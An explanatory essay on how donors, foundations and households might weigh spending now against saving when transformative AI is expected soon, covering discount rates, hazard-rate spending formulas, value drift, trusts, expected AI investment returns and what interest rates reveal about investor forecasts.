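# Spending now or saving for later when transformative AI is expected soon

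## The choice between spending and holding

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone who has money and expects such AI within a few years must decide how much to spend before it arrives and how much to hold, meaning keep invested to spend later. A foundation makes this choice when it sets its annual grants budget, and a couple in their forties make it when they decide whether to keep paying into a pension. The amount of money at stake has grown with the AI industry, since many people with shares in AI companies have promised donations that they have not yet made.

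People who all expect AI to advance very quickly can still disagree widely about how much to spend now. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argued for holding in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a recorded conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson. In a related draft, he estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts the figure at 30–50%. Its objections mainly concern how much money other donors will bring, how long it takes to learn to give well, and whether people will still be in charge when the saved money is spent, rather than when AI will advance.

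### Transformative AI and timelines

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). The definition is based on the AI's effects and doesn't specify its abilities, so it is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. The bar is very high, and an AI product would not meet it just by having a billion users.

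Much of the argument about when to spend money depends on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes very fast. AI systems that can do AI research can improve their successors' algorithms, and the successors can then do the next round of research faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that this loop can die out. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the second, but the second improves the third only 1.5-fold, progress slows again almost immediately. For progress to stay fast, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance. They think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not.

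MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological change even without the loop. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, with efficiency rising tenfold and computing power 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, growth near that rate would far outpace the human trend, and they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade. A foundation whose board meets four times a year would then face two and a half years' worth of ordinary change between meetings.

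A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. In conversation, people shorten it to a single year, usually the median, which leaves out much of what a donor needs to know. Michael Dickens, who has written several models of donation timing, used a log-normal distribution in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). This distribution has a long tail, so someone with a median of 30 years may still find 300 years plausible.

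A short timeline puts most of its probability within about ten years, and a confident one also leaves very little for later dates. Suppose two donors both have a median of 2030, but one puts 90% of the probability before 2034 while the other puts 30% after 2045. If both spend everything by the start of 2034, the first has a 10% risk of having nothing left when the decisive years come, and the second has a risk of at least 30%. Whether current forecasts justify the first donor's confidence is a separate question.

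A date also depends on which event it refers to. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* sorts its scenarios by the year in which AI can do all AI research and development, with 2045 as the "long" case. Someone with the same beliefs may name a later year for the transformation of the whole economy. A donor also needs to know how much good resources could do in each scenario, as well as how likely it is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) focuses on comparing the good resources could do and leaves the odds aside.

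### Large donors, small donors and households

The marginal value of a dollar is the good that one more dollar does at a given time and in a given future. A large donor's own spending changes that value. The first grants of the year go to the best projects and later ones to weaker projects, so the marginal value falls as the budget grows. The *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, counts budgets above $100 million as large. For a donor of that size, the choice between spending and holding is a choice of how fast to spend. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had potential assets of $11 billion and gave out somewhat over $200 million a year, roughly 2%, when MacAskill wrote *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019).

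A small donor can give everything away at once without noticeably changing what the next dollar can do. This simplifies the decision, but it is still hard. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) describes putting much of the money from a job at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the tax deduction immediately and lets the donor choose recipients later. Dickens now earns little, so the fund may hold most of a lifetime's donations and could not be replaced if the money were given at the wrong time. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) argues that if superintelligence comes soon and goes badly, the donor will not be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help. Both possibilities favour giving to global health now. Forethought is interested in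 waiting, but also finds the case for it much weaker for small donors.

A household spends on its own members, so the marginal value of its money is the difference one more dollar makes to their lives. Its mistakes are harder to repair than a small donor's. If a small donor gives too early, other donors can still fund the cause later, but nobody else is saving for the household's rent. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, calls MacAskill's advice to philanthropists "bonkers" but sees nothing wrong with saving for personal use.

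Many donors also have a household to provide for. MacAskill gives the example of someone who can either donate $100,000 in yearly instalments over a lifetime or save and donate $110,000 at the end, unless a misfortune with a 1% chance of happening forces them to use the money themselves. Saving gives an expected donation of $108,900, more than the $100,000 from donating yearly, and also provides a private safety net. But if there is also a 50% chance that AI makes the money useless before the end, the expected donation from saving drops to about $54,000.

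### The basic rule

Founders Pledge set out the arithmetic of waiting with an invented member called Mary, who can give $1 million today or invest it and give in ten years. The impact of waiting equals the impact of giving today, multiplied by the financial return, by a persistence factor for whether the money still reaches high-impact uses, and by the change in what the best opportunities achieve per dollar. Someone who expects transformative AI can use the same three factors. Hold a dollar only if:

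**growth factor × chance that the money is still usable × later value relative to now > 1**

The growth factor is the multiple by which the investment grows after inflation. Money is usable if it still exists, its holder still has the aims for which they saved it, and it can still buy something that serves those aims. The last factor compares the marginal value of a dollar later with that of a dollar now, assuming the money is usable. The risk that everyone dies therefore lowers only the chance of use, while the possibility that everyone becomes rich lowers the relative value. Counting the same disaster in both factors leads people to spend too much too soon.

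American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation over the last century, which would multiply money by 1.4 over five years. MacAskill thinks that rate is almost certainly too high for the future. Suppose, for illustration, that money held for five years has an even chance of staying usable, and that a usable dollar will then do 0.8 times as much good as a dollar does today. Even at 7%, a held dollar would do only 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56 times as much good as one spent now, so the donor should spend.

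If the money grows tenfold, with the same 0.5 chance of use and relative value of 0.8, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, and the donor should hold. The break-even point is a growth factor of 2.5, or about 20% a year for five years. Forethought regards returns of 10 to 100 times as plausible for a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously, so the tenfold case is close to the actual dispute. High growth alone does not justify holding, though. With a 0.2 chance of use and a relative value of 0.4, even tenfold growth gives only 0.8, and the donor should spend now.

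The middle factor can be low for reasons unrelated to AI. One is value drift, a change in a holder's aims between saving the money and spending it. In *The case for investing to give later* (2020), Sjir Hoeijmakers drew on three sources that together suggest a drift rate of about 10% a year among individuals in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Hoeijmakers guessed 2% for a committed donor who uses a well-designed legal vehicle. Over five years, the original aims have a 59% chance of surviving at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one. At 59%, ordinary stock-market growth doesn't make up for the drift (1.4 × 0.59 = 0.83), even if a dollar does just as much good later as now.

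These comparisons use expected values, which can be far from the typical outcome. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary would do better by waiting. It estimated that she would do nine times better on average, with a 90% credible interval from 0.1 to nearly 40. A few very good outcomes account for most of that average. A philanthropist may accept that gamble, but a household has more reason to worry about bad outcomes, because a dollar is worth far more to a family that has lost its income than to one that has just become rich.

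The rule also applies to each dollar separately, so the donor's size matters. In the first example, a small donor should give everything now. A large donor who starts spending will use up the best grants, so each further dollar does less good now and the relative value of a later dollar rises. With a growth factor of 1.4 and an even chance of use, the large donor should stop once a dollar spent later would do about 1.4 times as much good as another dollar spent now, and hold the rest. Even if the result for a five-year hold is below 1, holding for two years or twenty might do better.

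Donors asked whether to give now or later long before they considered when transformative AI might arrive. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to be invested for 200 years. Without transformative AI, the value of an investment, its usefulness and what it can buy usually change by a few per cent a year, so a five-year delay matters little. If transformative AI arrives soon, it could multiply the investment, end its usefulness and change what money can buy, all within a few years.

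That possibility is a problem for the calculation, because multiplying three separate averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. Founders Pledge considered correlations among its factors in 2020 and found them too weak to affect the overall balance. This is much harder to accept when AI is considered, since the same breakthrough that raises AI shares tenfold may also leave few good uses for money. The assumption of independence will have to be tested against the evidence on each factor.

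### When spending is an investment

Some grants are closer to investing than to using money up, because they do good mainly by making more money or more people available later. Founders Pledge calls this "investment-like giving". MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded that encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income. Its own lowest estimate was that each dollar it received led to $6 for the charities it recommends. Some of the money it raises also pays for its further fundraising, so the return compounds.

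A grant with a high return is not necessarily an investment in this sense. Studies of cash transfers to very poor families have found yearly returns of 30–39%, far above those of the stock market. But the gains belong to the families, who reasonably spend them on their own needs, and MacAskill argues that the benefits spread out until they grow no faster than the world economy, at about 2.25% a year. Fundraising does count as an investment because the money raised goes to causes the original donor would have chosen anyway.

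On a short timeline, the assets that matter most may be organisations and experienced people. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that institutions ideally need years to build a track record and earn the trust of policymakers, the media and AI companies, and that late money is a poor substitute for those years. Under the rule, a grant that builds such an organisation raises the relative value of every dollar held for later. Suppose a donor with $100 million expects tenfold growth, a 50% chance that the money gets used and a relative value of 0.8. Holding everything is worth 100 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400, in millions of today's dollars. If $5 million of early grants would raise the relative value to 0.9, the remaining $95 million is worth about 428, so the grants are worth making even if they do no good in the meantime.

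MacAskill accepts much of this. He divides philanthropy into ordinary donations, investing to donate more later, and spending now to help a donor give more, and give better, at the crucial time. He says this last, preparatory kind will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary and preparatory donations are quite similar in practice, because most grants give an organisation time to grow and a donor practice at choosing. Part of the gap between 5% and 30–50% therefore comes from disagreement about how much of today's grantmaking counts as preparation.

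The rest of that disagreement depends on what AI will be able to replace. If AI labour, meaning cognitive work bought from AI systems in place of human staff, can run a new organisation within weeks, then years spent building one lose much of their value. Forethought expects AI to remove the hiring bottleneck in roughly this way. MacAskill himself worries that giving well on a large scale may require real-world lessons that come one after another, and that no amount of AI labour can speed them up.

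## Discount rates and the chance that AI arrives first

The basic rule compares a dollar spent now with a dollar spent at one later date. A large donor has to divide a fund across many years, which is easier with a yearly discount rate than with a separate chance of use for every date. The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. It depends on several unrelated factors, and a short AI timeline changes only some of them.

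### What goes into the rate

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, who developed a theory of optimal saving in 1928, called it "ethically indefensible". Most people still discount their own future wellbeing, and their descendants' wellbeing even more.

Growing wealth is a different reason to prefer money now. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if people will be richer later, a later dollar will help them less. The Ramsey rule combines the two reasons:

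**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the interest rate at which people want neither to save more nor to save less. δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which they discount future wellbeing itself, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which the benefit of an extra dollar falls when someone consumes 1% more. If η is 1, consumption per person grows 2% a year and people discount future wellbeing by 3% a year, the interest rate is 5%.

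A philanthropist who rejects pure time preference still needs a δ, because the money might never do what its owner intended. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), Dickens estimated the risk of human extinction at between 0.001% and 0.2% a year. For expropriation, Dickens used a record of 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018, in which only Russia and China had expropriated investors nationwide. Weighting the countries by market size gives a risk of about 0.05% a year. δ includes only total losses, because later gains can't make up for them. Partial losses are counted as lower investment returns instead.

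A short timeline raises the yearly chance of an event that makes the money useless. It doesn't change pure time preference, which is a moral judgement rather than a forecast. It also doesn't obviously change the yearly risk of expropriation or value drift before AI arrives, and it leaves less time for either to happen. An institution with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing its aims has only a 3.4% chance of losing them within seven years. Growth and interest rates could also change enormously once AI arrives, but that is a separate effect on what saved money earns and what it can achieve.

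### The argument for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the best-known case for waiting. Interest rates are higher because other people are impatient. In the example above, invested money grows by 5% a year while helping someone becomes 2% more expensive, and impatience accounts for the 3% difference. A funder who isn't impatient can therefore do about 3% more good by waiting a year, and the gain compounds. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concluded that such funders should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

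Trammell illustrated the point with land in a podcast interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) about "patient philanthropy", published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease gets everything after the first century for about a tenth of the price. He also gave an extreme case, in which money earns 4.4% a year and people get 2% richer each year. After 279 years, giving the fund to ordinary investors in rich countries would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today, because the fund would have grown 165,000-fold while the investors would be only 250 times richer than their counterparts now.

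Founders Pledge used the same idea in *Investing to give*, and added that if humanity spends too much on the present, a patient donor can partly correct for this by saving. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) considers patient and impatient donors who support the same cause. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. A high chance that money will soon be useless has the same effect on a donor as impatience, so donors who disagree about timelines should split the spending in much the same way, with those who have short timelines funding the early years and those who have long timelines funding the later ones.

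Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people could invest donated money themselves. If they prefer to spend it on food and medicine, a foundation that invests it on their behalf is overriding their choice. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that he does mean to be more patient than the beneficiaries, because he thinks they care too little about their own futures and their descendants. This is coherent, but it makes patience a moral judgement about other people's choices as well as a financial opportunity.

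Bouchard also objects that waiting could save fewer lives. Spending $10 billion now at $5,500 per life would save about 1.8 million lives. Invested at 7% a year, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century. But if poor countries had by then reached today's American income and the cost of saving a life had risen to $7.5 million, it would save only about 1.2 million. Trammell accepts that waiting exactly 100 years might be worse than giving now. His argument implies only that some later date is probably better, and this is little help to a donor who doubts that the money will still matter by then.

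### A yearly spending share

A donor who is a cause's only funder, earns a constant return r and has a constant δ can calculate exactly how much to spend each year. Here η measures how quickly grants get worse as the year's budget grows. If η is 1.5, the last dollar of a doubled budget does only about 35% as much good as the last dollar of the original.

If the donor spends c(t) in year t, the last dollar does good in proportion to c(t)^−η. Waiting until then turns one dollar into e^(rt) dollars, and discounting multiplies the good by e^(−δt). A plan is best when moving a dollar from one year to another gains nothing, so c(t)^−η × e^((r−δ)t) must be the same in every year. This requires spending to grow at a rate of (r − δ)/η. A fund that pays out a constant share s grows at r − s, and so do its payments. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η gives the share:

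**s = (δ + (η − 1)r) / η**

If the return is 5%, η is 1.5 and δ is 0.5%, with δ covering a small allowance for value drift and expropriation but no pure time preference, a patient funder spends (0.5 + 0.5 × 5)/1.5 = 2.0% of the fund a year. The fund and its grants then both grow at 3% a year indefinitely. The 2.0% spending rate is higher than the rate at which American households with at least $500 million give, which Bridgespan (2026), a consultancy for charities, puts at about 1.2% of their assets a year. It is well below the 5% that American law requires private foundations to pay out.

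When η is 1, the return drops out of the formula and the share equals δ. As a rule of thumb, Trammell suggested spending each year the percentage you expect to lose to extinction, expropriation and drift. He estimated that effective altruism was then spending about 5% of its assets a year, which he thought was a little high. If η is low enough, the formula gives zero or less. Grants then get worse so slowly as spending rises that the donor always does better by waiting another year, and so never spends.

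### Turning a timeline into a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard h is constant, the chance that AI has not arrived by year t is e^(−ht). This falls to one half when t = 0.693/h, so a median arrival time of seven years corresponds to a hazard of 0.693/7, or 9.9% a year. Because the rate applies continuously, the chance that AI arrives within a given year, if it has not arrived before then, is slightly lower, at 9.4%.

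If money is worthless from the day AI arrives, grants planned for year t do good only if AI has not come by then. Their value must then be multiplied by e^(−ht) as well as by e^(−δt), which gives e^(−(δ+h)t). The hazard therefore adds directly to the discount rate, which rises from 0.5% to 10.4%. The spending share becomes (10.4 + 2.5)/1.5 = 8.6% a year.

With the same 5% return and 0.5% for other risks, the yearly shares are:

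| η | No AI hazard | 23-year median | 7-year median | 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 23.6% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.6% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 14.3% |

The 23-year column is close to what forecasters believed when Trammell was writing. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, and Dickens took the resulting 3% a year as the upper limit on AI's contribution to the discount rate. With η at 1.5, adding this 3% doubles the patient share, and a seven-year median more than doubles it again.

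Spending 2.0% of a fund each year from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2029 would pay out about 7% of its starting value, and spending 8.6% a year would pay out about 28%. These figures are close to MacAskill's 5% and the lower end of Manifund's 30–50%. The match is partly a coincidence, since MacAskill expects returns far above 5%. Still, it suggests that a donor can move from one position to the other just by deciding whether money stops being useful once AI arrives.

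An 8.6% share may seem low for a donor who expects money to become worthless soon. The fund shrinks by only 3.6% a year, so a donor who starts with $100 million would on average have about $73 million left, in today's money, when AI arrives and makes it useless. The share is low partly because grants get worse when more are made each year, and partly because the hazard is constant. After seven years without transformative AI, the median wait is still seven more years, so there is always a reason to keep some money back.

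Few people expect a constant hazard. The hazard is usually low for the next few months, rises as the expected systems come near, and falls again if they fail to appear, because a long delay suggests an unforeseen obstacle. Suppose two donors both expect a hazard of 3% a year for three years and then 15% a year for four, which gives each a median of about seven years. One thinks the hazard will then drop to 5%, and the other thinks it will stay at 15%. The same reasoning, applied to a changing hazard, implies that the first should start by spending at a rate of 6.3% a year and the second at 9.8%, even though their forecasts are identical for the first seven years.

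No single discount rate could represent both timelines, and even the general effect of a falling rate is hard to determine. Dickens found that in one reasonable model a falling rate barely changed what a donor should spend today, while in another the donor should simply spend at today's discount rate.

Adding the whole hazard also assumes that money is worthless after AI arrives. Forethought rejects this assumption and argues that AGI is not a deadline by which donors must spend. Dickens counted toward the hazard only the outcomes in which everyone dies or everyone has plenty, and thought that in other outcomes AI might well put saved resources to good use. If arrival had an even chance of making money worthless and otherwise left its value unchanged, only half the hazard would count and the share would be 5.3%. If a dollar did more good after arrival than before, the hazard would be a reason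 to save.

### When patience does not favour saving

A donor who cares equally about people at all times has a pure time preference of zero, but that alone doesn't mean the donor should save. Trammell's argument for saving works only if the donor's whole discount rate is lower than the impatience built into interest rates, and pure time preference is just one part of the donor's discount rate.

In his example, the reward for patience is 3% a year. A hazard of 3% a year would cancel it, and implies a median of 23 years until AI arrives, about what Metaculus forecast in 2020. With a seven-year median, a dollar held for ten years would do 1.35 times as much good as a dollar spent now if it could still be used, but the chance of that is only 37%, so it would do about half as much good in expectation. In the 279-year example, the same median implies a constant hazard of 9.9% a year, and the chance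 that the money remains useful for that long is about one in a trillion.

Trammell accepted this at the time. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the argument fails if value drift exceeds other people's impatience, and that donors who expect transformative AI within a decade have an important but temporary opportunity to spend. He said there was perhaps a one in three chance that he would decide within five years that he should have recommended less saving.

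He also pointed out that people can easily confuse the discount rate with another reason for urgency, the chance to reduce a risk. Suppose rays from space had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and nobody could do anything about it. This would add one percentage point to δ and, with η at 1.5, raise the spending share by only about two-thirds of a point. Extinction risks feel much more urgent because people usually think they can reduce them. A donor who thinks grants could make AI's arrival go better therefore has a reason to spend that the formula doesn't include.

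A better defence of patience relies on uncertainty about the hazard itself. Suppose a small donor keeps the seven-year median but thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI will not arrive for centuries. After subtracting 0.5% a year for drift and expropriation, the gain from waiting is 2.5% a year. A dollar held for 30 years is expected to do only about 0.27 times as much good as one spent today. But the chance that AI has still not arrived stays at 10% or more for centuries while the gains keep compounding, so after about 92 years holding has a higher expected value than spending now.

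On these numbers, a donor with a short timeline does worst by holding money for a few decades. Spending soon is better, and so, in theory, is a fund that lasts more than a century. The fund's advantage is fragile, though. It assumes that impatience keeps interest rates high for generations, and if the fund drifted from its purpose at a rate of 2% a year instead of 0.5%, the break-even point would move from 92 years to about 230. This supports Bouchard's complaint that arguments for patience rely on numbers nobody can know.

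### Value drift and binding a fund

Dickens based the 10% yearly rate of value drift for individuals on rough evidence about effective altruists: 40% of people who had signed a giving pledge did not report keeping it, surveys suggested that about 60% of members remained after four or five years, and 45% of one person's contacts remained after five. Some of those people may only have stopped answering surveys. But if the rate is right, a donor has an even chance of losing their original aims in just under seven years, which makes drift as strong a reason to spend early as a seven-year AI timeline. Including both risks in δ raises the spending share from 8.6% to 14.9%. One survey found less drift among wealthier donors, so the 10% rate is probably too high for the very rich.

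The simplest protection against value drift is a donor-advised fund. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, argues that if drift is common, a dollar in an ordinary savings account is worth much less than a dollar in such a fund, because its owner may spend it on something else. Donors can't take money back from the fund, but they can still lose interest in the cause and give the money to a different charity. Governments can also change the rules. In 2021, US senators Angus King and Charles Grassley proposed a law that would have pressured donor-advised funds to pay out sooner.

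A charitable trust can legally bind its trustees to a stated purpose, enforceable in court. Trammell looked briefly at institutions designed to last and estimated that they lost their money or their aims at a rate of about 0.5% a year. He called the figure very tentative, partly because it is hard to tell when an institution has drifted. Medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty had palaces two centuries later, and when reformers broke away to restore the original rule, the money stayed with the old order. A reader commenting on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* adds that many institutions have survived for centuries only by changing their values, as the Catholic Church has done since the eleventh century. Counting survivors therefore makes drift look rarer than it is.

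Trusts can also keep following their founders' instructions after those instructions stop making sense. ScotsCare has helped poor Scots in London for about 400 years, long after their poverty stopped being one of the city's most pressing problems. The Rhodes scholarships were originally for white men only, and Trammell's interviewers believed it had taken an act of parliament to change that. This is a serious worry for anyone writing a trust's rules before transformative AI arrives, because a purpose narrow enough for a court to enforce may make no sense a few years later. A purpose as broad as "do the most good" would still apply, but trustees could use it to defend almost any spending.

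One compromise is to rely more on people's judgment than on rules. A committee that replaces one member at a time can adapt without changing direction all at once. Founders Pledge set up its Patient Philanthropy Fund partly along these lines in 2021, as a special trust with what is now a five-person committee. It plans to make the fund independent once the fund reaches $100 million, or after ten years if the fund has at least $10 million. According to its *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), the fund held about $2.6 million and was giving away between 0.1% and 1% a year while it waited for an exceptional opportunity. Some donors were already reconsidering patience because of AI, and Founders Pledge advised them to support urgent work as well.

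Such arrangements also take time to build. Founders Pledge spent nearly two years preparing the fund. If the median forecast for AI's arrival is seven years away, there is an 18% chance that it arrives within two years, so a donor who wants this kind of protection can't put off setting it up.

Dickens suggests spreading money among several like-minded holders, so that if one person's values change, only part of the total is lost. This works if the holders' values change independently. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a whole movement can collapse or adopt worse priorities, in which case all the holders fail together. Dividing the money also gives governments less reason to seize it. Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs came to own more than a tenth of some Middle Eastern economies, and many eventually lost their property to the state. Trammell was unsure, however, whether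 large funds face a higher risk of expropriation than small ones.

The strongest commitment device Forethought has discussed is for donors to transfer their money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor return to the idea in *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), arguing that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. Several years of wealth and public attention may change a founder who has just become a billionaire, and an irrevocable transfer prevents the founder from taking the money back later.

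An irrevocable transfer to trustees also prevents the donor from redirecting the money if the trustees turn out to be careless or the donor learns something important about AI. The transfer replaces the donor's drift with the trustees', so it helps only if theirs is slower. For a donor who would drift at 10% a year, reducing that to the 2% that Hoeijmakers guessed for a well-designed legal vehicle could justify accepting trustees who are somewhat worse at choosing grants. A foundation that drifts at only 0.5% a year has little to gain, so giving up control permanently is probably not worth it.

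## How fast held money can grow

The spending shares in the table above assume a 5% return, as Dickens usually does. The 10- to 100-fold growth that MacAskill and Davidson consider plausible would require returns of 58% to 151% a year over five years, or 26% to 58% over ten. In their July 2026 conversation for Forethought, they added that share prices don't seem to reflect the possibility of such growth.

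Supporters of AI investing offer a simple argument for returns this high. AI, robotics, semiconductors and the companies that supply them make up about 3% of the world's capital. If an intelligence explosion raises that to 90%, someone who owns a slice of the whole group could see their share of the world's capital grow 30-fold, which is 41% a year if spread over a decade. Better-chosen investments could grow faster.

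A high return can be a reason for a large donor to spend more now rather than hold more, because the donor will soon be much richer. In the spending formula, with η at 1.5 and a seven-year median, raising the return from 5% to the rate that produces tenfold growth in five years raises the share spent each year from 8.6% to 22%. Both figures assume that money becomes worthless when AI arrives, which MacAskill disputes.

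### From the industry to the shareholder

The 30-fold figure describes an industry, and its shareholders could gain much less. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $100 billion of new shares and spends the money on data centres. The company is now worth $200 billion, but the original shareholders own half of it and are no richer. Much of the AI industry's growth will probably come from new capital like this. In one estimate circulating among AI safety donors, Anthropic grows from 0.3% of the world's wealth to 13%, a 43-fold increase, but this dilution halves shareholders' gain.

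Competition can pass the gains from AI on to customers. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) cites two studies in which these models cost 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones. If that gap lasts, AI could transform the economy without making its developers' shareholders very rich. Some of the eventual winners may also be companies that don't exist yet, or private companies whose shares the public can buy only after most of their growth. But *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025) points out that AI companies could make large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, even if AI adds little to economic growth.

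Governments may also want a larger share of the gains from AI. In a 2026 Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the University of Virginia economist said the theoretical ideal would be to tax those who gain from AI and redistribute the money to everyone. A foundation pays little or no tax when it sells shares, but a higher tax on company profits would still make those shares worth less. Today's share prices also reflect some optimism about AI, so they could fall a long way if AI falls short of expectations.

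Suppose dilution removes half of the 30-fold gain, half of what remains goes to companies the investor couldn't buy, and higher taxes take 40% of the rest. The investor's multiple is then 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5. If there is an even chance of that and an even chance that the shares lose half their value, the average multiple is 2.5, which is the break-even growth factor in the earlier five-year example. With an 80% chance of the good outcome, the average is 3.7, and with a 20% chance it is 1.3.

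All of these inputs are guesses, but they suggest that MacAskill and Davidson's range would be hard to reach. If the good and bad cases are equally likely, an average multiple of 10 requires a multiple of 19.5 in the good case, so the deductions together could not exceed about a third of the 30-fold gain.

### Whether investors have already priced it in

A few specialist AI funds have done so well that some donors expect them to return 50–100% a year. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people who bet on their own detailed view of AI had earned far more than the market. Dickens objects to treating that record as a forecast, and argues that anyone who extrapolates should use the whole market's long-run return of about 5% a year. Dickens also argues that a recent rise in a group of shares is not enough reason to expect them to beat the market, because every other investor can see that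 rise too.

Dickens cites Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, who found that share prices tend to reverse over three to five years, so unusually good performance tends to precede poor performance. Mutual funds don't show the same reversal, but the returns of successful funds fall back towards the average. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green attributed this to investors adding money to a successful fund until its manager runs out of good ideas. A fund that invested a few hundred million dollars in obscure suppliers can't do the same with tens of billions. One reader of Manifund's reply to MacAskill said that if outsize returns were so easy, everyone able to earn them should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

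Dickens's objection weakens the extrapolation but not the 30-fold argument, which doesn't use past returns. That argument is a specific view about the future that most investors don't share. Ignoring interest and risk, a share's price is fair when it equals the average outcome. In the example above, with multiples of 4.5 and 0.5, the price is fair if the good outcome has a 12.5% chance. A buyer who gives it 50% is claiming to know better than the average investor about an industry that thousands of well-paid analysts study. People who made that claim a few years ago earned a lot, but prices have risen since, so the next buyer needs a more extreme view to expect the same return.

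Regardless of anyone's forecast, AI shares could also have low expected returns if investors buy them as insurance against AI taking away their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who pay extra for this protection, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. A donor whose income isn't at risk would be paying for insurance they don't need. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, and it establishes only that this mechanism is possible, not how large the premium is.

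### Interest rates as a test

If investors expected transformative AI soon, that expectation should also affect assets unrelated to the AI industry. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the clearest sign would be a large rise in real (after-inflation) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. As lenders become scarcer, real rates rise. Their benchmark for AI that goes well is growth of 30% a year, which under the Ramsey rule would put the real interest rate above 30% if η is 1.

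Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors discount them more. If δ is 1% and η is 2, the interest rate rises from 5% to 11% when growth rises from 2% to 5%. A share whose dividends grow in line with the economy is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. That gap widens from 3 to 6 percentage points, so the share loses half its value. An AI company's profits would have to grow considerably faster than the economy for its shareholders to gain.

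Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates, using data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. In the blog post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong. Rates have risen since then. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. Halperin takes this to mean that investors don't expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next 20.

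This is much better evidence about confident forecasts than about cautious ones. In the standard theory, a bond payment is worth nothing to someone who is dead or already has everything they want. A 10% chance of either outcome within 30 years should therefore cut the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from the other influences on interest rates. But if AI's arrival always led to one of those outcomes, a constant hazard with a seven-year median would raise yields by 9.9 points, the same amount it added to the donor's discount rate. A real rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with most investors having a seven-year median, but it is compatible with their giving transformative AI a 10% chance within 30 years.

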